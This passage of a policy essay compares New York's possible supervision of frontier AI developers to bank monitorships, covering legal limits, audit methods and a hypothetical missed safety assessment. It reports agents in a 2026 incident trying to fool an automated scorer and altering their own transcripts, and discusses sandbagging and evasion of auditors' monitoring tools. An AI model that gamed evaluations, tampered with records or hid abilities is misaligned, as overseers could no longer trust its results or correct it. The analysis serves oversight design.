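In 2017 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, the bank that had persuaded PwC to alter its report, left the Department's supervision by changing its charter. The Department was again investigating the bank's controls on sanctions and money laundering when, on 30 October, the bank asked the OCC to convert its state licences into federal ones, according to Shearman's *Bank Of Tokyo Mitsubishi Sues DFS*. The OCC agreed eight days later. That day the bank expelled the state's examiners from its Manhattan branch, according to a letter from the Department described in The Wall Street Journal's *Mitsubishi UFJ Skirts New York Probe* (2017).

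The Department issued an order claiming that it still had authority over the bank, and the bank sued. Maria Vullo, then superintendent, replied that the federal licences were invalid. American Banker's *Bank of Tokyo charter switch was 'regulatory arbitrage,' Vullo says* reported her complaint that the bank had shopped for a regulator. The switch was unusually fast. The OCC had taken several months over a similar request from UBS, according to American Banker's *MUFG draws Senate scrutiny for its switch to OCC*. But the Department's reputation may have encouraged the bank to leave. The president of a New York business group said in BloombergQuint's *New York Battles `Invalid' Regulator Switch by Tokyo Bank* that the industry considered the Department's settlements arbitrary and too large.

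The bank still faced federal supervision. The OCC approved the move on condition that the New York branches accept a federal consent order, according to the OCC's 2019 consent order. In February 2019, the OCC found weaknesses in the bank's money-laundering controls going back to June 2016 and ordered it to fix them (OCC 2019). The order carried no financial penalty, according to American Banker's *MUFG branches ordered to improve anti-money-laundering compliance*.

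The bank and the Department settled that June. MUFG (2019) announced that the bank would pay $33 million and that the Department would stop challenging its federal licences. The payment was about a tenth of what the bank had paid in 2014 over the PwC report, and the bank stressed that it was neither a penalty nor part of a regulatory order. The Department lost its chance to publish findings or require a monitor. Because the case settled, no court decided how much authority the Department keeps over a company that leaves state supervision during an investigation.

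An AI developer has no federal charter to switch to. It could not escape the RAISE Act by moving its offices out of New York, because the Act also applies to companies that deploy or operate frontier models there. It could withdraw its models from the state, but it would then lose New York's banks, law firms and media companies to rivals that stayed.

A developer could more realistically escape the state law by persuading Congress to preempt it or the Justice Department to challenge it. Success would usually free its competitors too, so the developer would gain less of an individual advantage than the bank did. Representative Jayapal's proposed federal charters could make AI regulation much more like bank regulation. If Congress adopted them, New York would want the federal law to let states finish investigations already under way. New York could not secure this by itself, because a state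 statute cannot limit what Congress may preempt.

### Searches of offices, logs and model weights

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. If the owner refuses entry, an inspector normally needs a warrant. But a judge can issue an administrative warrant based on a neutral inspection schedule, without evidence that the business has broken the law. A plan to examine every large developer yearly could qualify as a neutral schedule.

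The Supreme Court has made an exception for a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
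- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute does the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting their time, place and scope.

New York could make a good case on the first condition, given the scale of the harms the RAISE Act addresses. Surprise inspections would be harder to justify. A developer can delete files, just as a junkyard owner can move a stolen car in an hour, but automatic backups and a duty to preserve records would reduce the risk of deletion.

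The developer would first argue that the exception doesn't cover its industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court listed only four industries it had recognised as closely regulated: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had long licensed and inspected them, and frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation. The state could answer that the Court also considered whether an industry poses a clear and significant risk to the public, but it would be unwise to rely on a court adding AI development as a fifth industry.

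*Patel* offers a safer method. Los Angeles had required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this down because the hotelier had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. It suggested that officers could use an administrative subpoena, which the hotelier could challenge before complying. The AI office could likewise send a written demand, give the developer perhaps ten days to object, and go to a judge if the two sides disagreed. Courts already allow searches without a warrant in emergencies when there is no time to get one.

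Inspecting a developer's offices raises the fewest new problems. Examiners could visit on a schedule, interview staff and read records of release decisions, using a warrant if the developer refused to admit them.

Logs of customers' conversations need more care than records of safety tests. Test records are ordinary business documents, and a subpoena for them must mainly be relevant and reasonably limited. Conversation logs may contain medical or legal secrets, and federal privacy law may restrict the state's access to them. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge in Manhattan applied *Patel* to online records and blocked a city law requiring monthly data on every host. An examiner checking whether a model helps with weapons should request flagged incidents with the names removed rather than every conversation.

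For model weights, the scope of the search matters most. Examiners can usually run their tests on the developer's own computers, so a statute that let the state take a copy of the weights would be harder to defend as reasonable. If the state leaked them, the developer could also have a claim for compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution's protection of private property can cover trade secrets.

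A developer could consent to all this in advance, as Coinbase did when it signed its supervisory agreement. But if the state required unlimited consent as a condition of registration, a court might treat that as an attempt to avoid the Fourth Amendment. Consent to an examination with the safeguards in *Patel* would be much safer.

### Regulatory threats and settlements

The Department has already tested how far a regulator may go in pressuring the companies it supervises. In 2017 it began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed for gun owners, some of which broke New York law. The NRA alleged that Vullo, the superintendent in the Tokyo bank dispute, privately told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped dealing with gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational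 risks of working with the NRA.

Three insurance firms signed consent orders with the Department, paid more than $13 million in total, and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo, the Department's former superintendent, could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law against its partners, but could not threaten enforcement to punish the NRA's advocacy.

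In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that qualified immunity protected Vullo from the NRA's claim for damages, because earlier cases had not clearly established by 2018 that conduct like hers was unlawful. An official who did the same now would have a weaker defence, and qualified immunity doesn't prevent a court from ordering an official to stop.

The decision does not threaten an ordinary monitorship. The Department pressed Coinbase to accept a monitor in response to documented failures in the company's controls, and the remedy addressed those failures. The AI office could likewise offer a developer that had skipped safety tests a lower penalty if it agreed to let a monitor check the next ones.

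The office could violate the First Amendment if it used that leverage to control what people say. It would come close to what the NRA alleged if officials hinted that they would drop an investigation once a developer's chief executive stopped campaigning against RAISE Act 2.0, or if they told banks to reconsider lending to the developer because of its politics. The office could protect itself by recording the violation before it began negotiating and by leaving out any term unrelated to repairing it. Private meetings about a developer's public statements would be especially risky.

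### Compelled speech

Developers can also object that requiring safety reports forces them to speak. The First Amendment generally restricts laws that compel speech, but *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) gave states more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information about a commercial service. The outcome depends largely on whether a court treats a risk assessment as a fact about a product or as an opinion.

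Developers can argue that state disclosure rules unconstitutionally compel speech, and two 2024 decisions from the federal appeals court that covers California support that argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it applied similar reasoning to a law that made online businesses assess the risks their services posed to children. xAI made a compelled-speech argument against Colorado's disclosure rules, and Trump's executive order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws open to the same objection.

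These rulings do not bind courts in New York, where the federal appeals court has been more willing to uphold requirements to disclose facts. In 2009 it let New York City require chain restaurants to post calorie counts. The RAISE Act also deals mostly with dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, which are more like the hazards of a chemical plant than a debate about hate speech. But deciding that a catastrophic risk is acceptably low takes more judgement than reporting a calorie count, so a court could uphold the duty to publish test results and strike down a duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

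Examining developers would be less open to a First Amendment objection than requiring them to publish. An examiner who reads a test log does not make the developer say anything new, and a monitor who writes a report is giving their own opinion. New York could therefore reduce its risk of losing a First Amendment case by asking developers for fewer new written statements and more of the records they already keep.

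## Whether a bank monitor's methods would work on an AI developer

A monitor could check whether an AI developer keeps its safety promises much as monitors have checked banks, by comparing written procedures with what staff and software did. Judging whether a model is safe would be much harder. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which establish whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, can control the risks. The Department wanted Coinbase's monitor to do both kinds of review.

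### The five tasks

A bank monitor first learns how the company's controls should work, then tests a sample of them. If a control has failed, the monitor conducts a look-back. The monitor also reviews or helps write a repair plan, and reports to the Department on its progress. All five tasks have equivalents at an AI developer.

| Task | Records | Tests | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline review | Every dated version of the framework, unredacted; a list of all models in use, including internal ones | Trace each promise to a procedure and a responsible employee | Executives in charge of safety; authors of the framework |
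| Sample testing | Release checklists, test results, approval emails | Repeat some of the developer's tests; confirm that it released the model it tested | Test engineers; managers who approved releases |
| Look-back | Old logs, saved model versions, incident reports | Run the corrected test or filter on old models and conversations | Staff who monitor use and respond to incidents |
| Remediation plan | Findings, budgets, staffing plans | Try each repair before the developer relies on it | Heads of safety, security and engineering |
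| Progress report | Evidence for each repair; changes since the last report | Repeat the tests that failed | The board; employees, in private |

For the baseline review, the monitor would have to turn the framework into specific requirements it can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They break the promise into five controls, including naming two employees to watch the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A monitor who found minutes for only three of the year's four quarterly reviews could record a failure without knowing any machine learning.

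A large bank handles millions of payments, but an AI developer may release only a handful of major models a year, so a monitor could check every release. Smaller decisions, such as giving an internal model access to new tools, are more numerous. Suppose a developer made forty of these in a year and skipped the safety check for four. A random sample of ten would miss all four about 30 per cent of the time, so the monitor should also review the decisions that look riskiest.

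The monitor could repeat some of the developer's own safety tests, which would help catch a developer that had reported only its best results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for the companies closest to the state of the art. The approach resembles the Standard Chartered monitor's test of the detection rules.

However, a model can answer the same question differently each time, whereas a bank's detection rule always gives the same result for the same payment. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts on average, a test of fifty attempts will miss it about 36 per cent of the time, and a test of 150 will miss it about 5 per cent of the time. A monitor who got a worse result than the developer would have to run the test many more times before accusing the developer of hiding something.

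A look-back might begin when a developer discovers in June that its filter for questions about biological weapons has not screened conversations in several languages since January. The developer would run the corrected filter over those five months of conversations, investigate the ones it flagged, and decide whether to close accounts or alert the authorities. But if the developer deleted conversations after thirty days, it could check only the last month, much as Coinbase could not account for its handling of suspicious activity in 2018 and 2019.

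The remediation plan and progress reports would need the least change. A plan might require the developer to hire more testers, repair the filter and keep logs longer. The order could also bar wider release of a model until the monitor approved the repair, a condition like the one the Department placed on Standard Chartered's Hong Kong business.

### What outside reviewers learned about the Hugging Face attack

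According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI took about a week to learn that agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigations that followed are the best available evidence of what outsiders can find out inside a frontier developer.

OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also gave access to two independent researchers from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three published their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

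The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They used these to show that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to their test, as a common account of the attack held. They also estimated how many agents took part and traced how the agents had divided up the work. A monitor doing a look-back would use the same method, and it seems to have worked well.

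OpenAI and the researchers had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to supply a more complete set of transcripts. The extra time mattered because on the third visit the researchers learned that they had mistaken an agent's name for the label of a project phase. The transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on AI tools to read them, and they described those tools as often unreliable.

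OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the review. The researchers therefore could not check whether the company had fixed the problem, which is most of a bank monitor's work. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or confirm its claims. OpenAI could redact non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the review, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. PwC and Promontory gave the regulators no comparable account of their clients' changes.

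METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Even without a fee, it depends on good relationships with developers, as it acknowledged. It said that fear of discouraging developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgements while drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. A monitor with a legal right of access could worry less about being invited back.

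METR later said a thorough investigation would require researchers to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called for compulsory investigations after serious incidents, with access like that of the federal board that investigates plane crashes. Such an investigation would be better than a monitorship for establishing the cause of one accident. A monitor would be more useful afterwards, when someone has to check the repairs for a year or two.

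### Differences between banks and AI developers

#### The developer writes the standard

Unlike a bank, a developer can rewrite the framework it has to follow. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires only that the developer publish and justify a material change within thirty days, so a monitor could record a missed test in May and find in June that the framework no longer required that test.

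Vague promises are a more ordinary problem. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause in which Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply with this clause whether or not it asked an expert. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace such clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action, and that reviewers point out the promises they cannot assess.

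Still, the monitor's best discovery at Standard Chartered came from checking the bank against its own rulebook. A company's own document can be a useful standard if it is specific and stays unchanged for long enough. A consent order could help by requiring the developer to notify the monitor before changing its framework, and to leave any promise it has broken in the framework until it has fixed the breach. Even then, the monitor could not say that a weak framework broke the law, because the Act sets no minimum level of safety.

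#### Models change quickly

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer may leave the model unchanged but loosen a filter, connect the model to new tools or send some customers to a different version. A two-year monitorship could outlast several generations of models.

But Coinbase also outgrew its controls, and the way it hired, trained and checked its staff was still stable enough for its monitor to review. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That approach suits a monitor, who reviews the company as a whole.

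The comparison with Coinbase is limited because Coinbase mostly had more of the same kinds of alert, whereas a new model may have an ability that makes last year's test too easy. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it happens, and use software to watch for changes in settings. A monitor at an AI developer would need all three kinds of check, and should state which model version and settings each finding covers.

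#### Few experts are independent

Many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies that a monitor would review. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the developer they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. This is a reasonable compromise while the field is small, but one specialist may be the only team member who can tell whether a test was any good.

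Homewood and colleagues suggest that one of the Big Four accounting firms could lead a compliance review, because these firms have strong reputations and experience with sensitive information. They concede that the firms know little about frontier AI. Two of the four, Deloitte and PwC, also have a history of altered reports. Specialist evaluation firms understand the models much better, but they rely on developers for access and in 2025 had no experience of compliance reviews.

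A mixed team would address the gap in skills but not the pressure to please the client. The AI office could reduce that pressure by choosing the lead firm itself and talking privately to the technical subcontractors, whose doubts the lead firm might otherwise leave out of its final report.

#### Access creates a security risk

Outside reviewers could expose a developer's model weights, which are far more valuable to a thief than a bank's compliance manual. They could also expose less obvious secrets, such as how the developer trains its models or where its defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

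Most of the monitor's work would not require a copy of the weights. The monitor could read approval records on a computer the developer supplied and test models through the developer's own systems, but the developer might watch those tests and prepare for the next round. Brundage and colleagues describe software that protects both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Until it works on full-sized models, a state would probably have to accept some limits on its tests.

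#### A model may recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists this among the differences between frontier AI and older regulated industries, because the system under review can recognise a check and plan around it. At a bank, money launderers also adapt to the rules, but the bank's software does not.

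The agents in the Hugging Face attack interfered with their own records. METR found successful alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A monitor could not treat such a transcript as proof of what happened, and the same was true of Standard Chartered's edited payment messages. In both cases the remedy is to compare the suspect record with one that the person or system could not edit, such as a network log.

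Detecting sandbagging is harder. A monitor might compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, test a version without safeguards, or look for signs of concealment in the model's internal workings. None of these methods could prove that the model had no hidden abilities. The monitor could still check whether the developer ran every test it had promised. That finding would be narrower, but it would be the easiest one for the Attorney General to base a case on.

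### How much a monitor could promise

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, and estimate what they would cost with, in their words, "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
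| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A bank monitorship is closest to the third level, because the monitor stays for years and investigates problems as far as the order allows. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be feasible for AI by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They also insisted that someone other than the developer pay the auditors at this level, a requirement the Department's monitors would not meet because the banks they oversee pay them.

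New York could more realistically expect the second level in 2027. Auditors could then find careless work, selective reporting and differences between policy and practice. That would cover much of what went wrong at Coinbase, as well as the faulty software at Standard Chartered. They might miss a deliberate omission like Swedbank's. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is much less than Promontory charged Standard Chartered.

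Audits at any of these levels need someone with the power to act on the results. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving that power to public servants, as in bank supervision. Developers could not train models above a set size unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff, even if they did not suspect a violation. They would begin with informal advice and could go as far as delaying a release or revoking a licence.

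This would let a supervisor who thought a developer's framework was poor demand a better one, even if the developer had complied with it. A compliance monitor cannot do that. Supervisors would have a great deal of discretion, however, and Wills concedes that they may use it arbitrarily, defer to an industry that pays much higher salaries, or attract hackers who want the secrets they hold. He hopes public service and real decision-making power would attract good staff. That may work for a small team, but the AI office would have to compete with some of the best-paying employers in the country.

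In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation can meet the goal, where the goal is important enough to justify the discretion it gives supervisors, and where supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets these conditions. A sceptic could reply that New York has not yet tried its reporting rules or an annual audit, so it is too early to say that milder measures would not be enough. Wills's best answer is that fixed rules would go out of date quickly, and that supervisors can learn about a risk before anyone knows what rule to write.

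Other writers also start from finance. The forum post *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats finance as a more helpful comparison than nuclear power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) addresses risks that build up at several developers at once by borrowing the buffers and stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. A monitor inside one company would probably miss such risks. *Who Can Say No?* says the comparison with bank supervisors fails at national borders, and New York already had trouble of this kind with Swedbank's files in the Baltic states.

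### A missed assessment in March 2027

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework that an outside firm will assess every new frontier model for catastrophic risk before release. The firm needs three more weeks, but a rival is about to launch. On 15 March 2027 the developer releases its model without the assessment.

| | Present Act | S10373 | Examination with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would probably notice | A reader of the transparency report, or an employee | The annual verifier, if nobody noticed earlier | The monitor |
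| When | 15 March if the report is candid; perhaps never if it is not | Up to a year or so later | Before the release, if the monitor checks release files in advance |
| Who could force a correction | The Attorney General, through a court | The Attorney General, through a court | The office, by its own order |

#### Under the present Act

The developer must publish a transparency report by the day of release and summarise in it how far third-party evaluators were involved. If the developer admits that the evaluators had not finished their assessment, anyone who compares the report with the framework can see the breach that day. But the developer might write only that it "worked with outside experts throughout development", and most readers would assume that the evaluators had finished. The outside firm would know that they had not, but its contract might forbid it to say so.

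The AI office might not receive anything that revealed the problem. A skipped assessment is not a critical safety incident, so the developer would not have to report it within 72 hours. The quarterly summary due by 30 April covers the developer's internal use of its models and might not mention a public release. The researchers at Binghamton would be no better informed, because they depend on what companies disclose, as Engadget notes.

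The developer might also claim that it had changed its framework on 14 March to allow assessments after release. It would have until 13 April to publish the change, and until it did, outsiders would be reading a version that no longer applied. To disprove the claim, the Attorney General would need emails or approval records showing when the developer decided on the change. If it had made the change after 15 March, it would still have broken the framework in force on the day of release.

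The office could not order the developer to finish the assessment. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for the missed assessment, and perhaps another if the transparency report was misleading. She can also seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality, but that power might not cover a single missed assessment. Bad press coverage might well prompt the developer to finish the assessment voluntarily, possibly sooner than a lawsuit would.

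#### Under S10373

The verification bill could hardly be law by March 2027, but even if it were, a summary of the verifier's report might not be published until almost a year after the release. The text that Smith Moses reproduces requires a report every year but doesn't specify the month. A verifier that started in the autumn and finished on 31 December would have until 29 February 2028 to publish the summary.

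The verifier would be much more likely than an ordinary reader to find the breach. It could ask for the outside firm's report, discover that the report was unfinished on 15 March, and check the date of any change to the framework. It should also catch the vague sentence in the transparency report when it checks the developer's public statements.

By then the outside firm would probably have finished its work and the developer might have replaced the model. The verifier would mainly document the breach for the Attorney General and make the developer less likely to repeat it. The bill does not require the verifier to warn the office when it first finds a problem, so the office would need to know when to ask for the report.

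#### Under examination with a monitor

Now suppose that New York has given the office a bank examiner's powers, and that a monitor is already at the developer because of an earlier failure. The monitor reviews the release file in the second week of March and finds no outside assessment in it. The monitor can tell the office the same day, and the office can warn the developer before it releases the model.

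If the developer went ahead anyway, the office could order it to correct the breach and charge a penalty for each day of delay. Under terms like those in the Coinbase order, the developer would normally have ten days after written notice to show that it had fixed the problem. A notice dated 16 March would give it until 26 March, but the outside firm would not finish until about 5 April. The developer would have to withdraw the model, restrict it to a small group of testers or ask for more time. Withdrawal would achieve little if the developer had published the weights, because other people would already have copies.

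The response would be this quick only because of the earlier failure. A developer with a clean record would have only the annual examination, so if the examiners had last visited in February, they might not return until February 2028, when the verifier's summary would be due.
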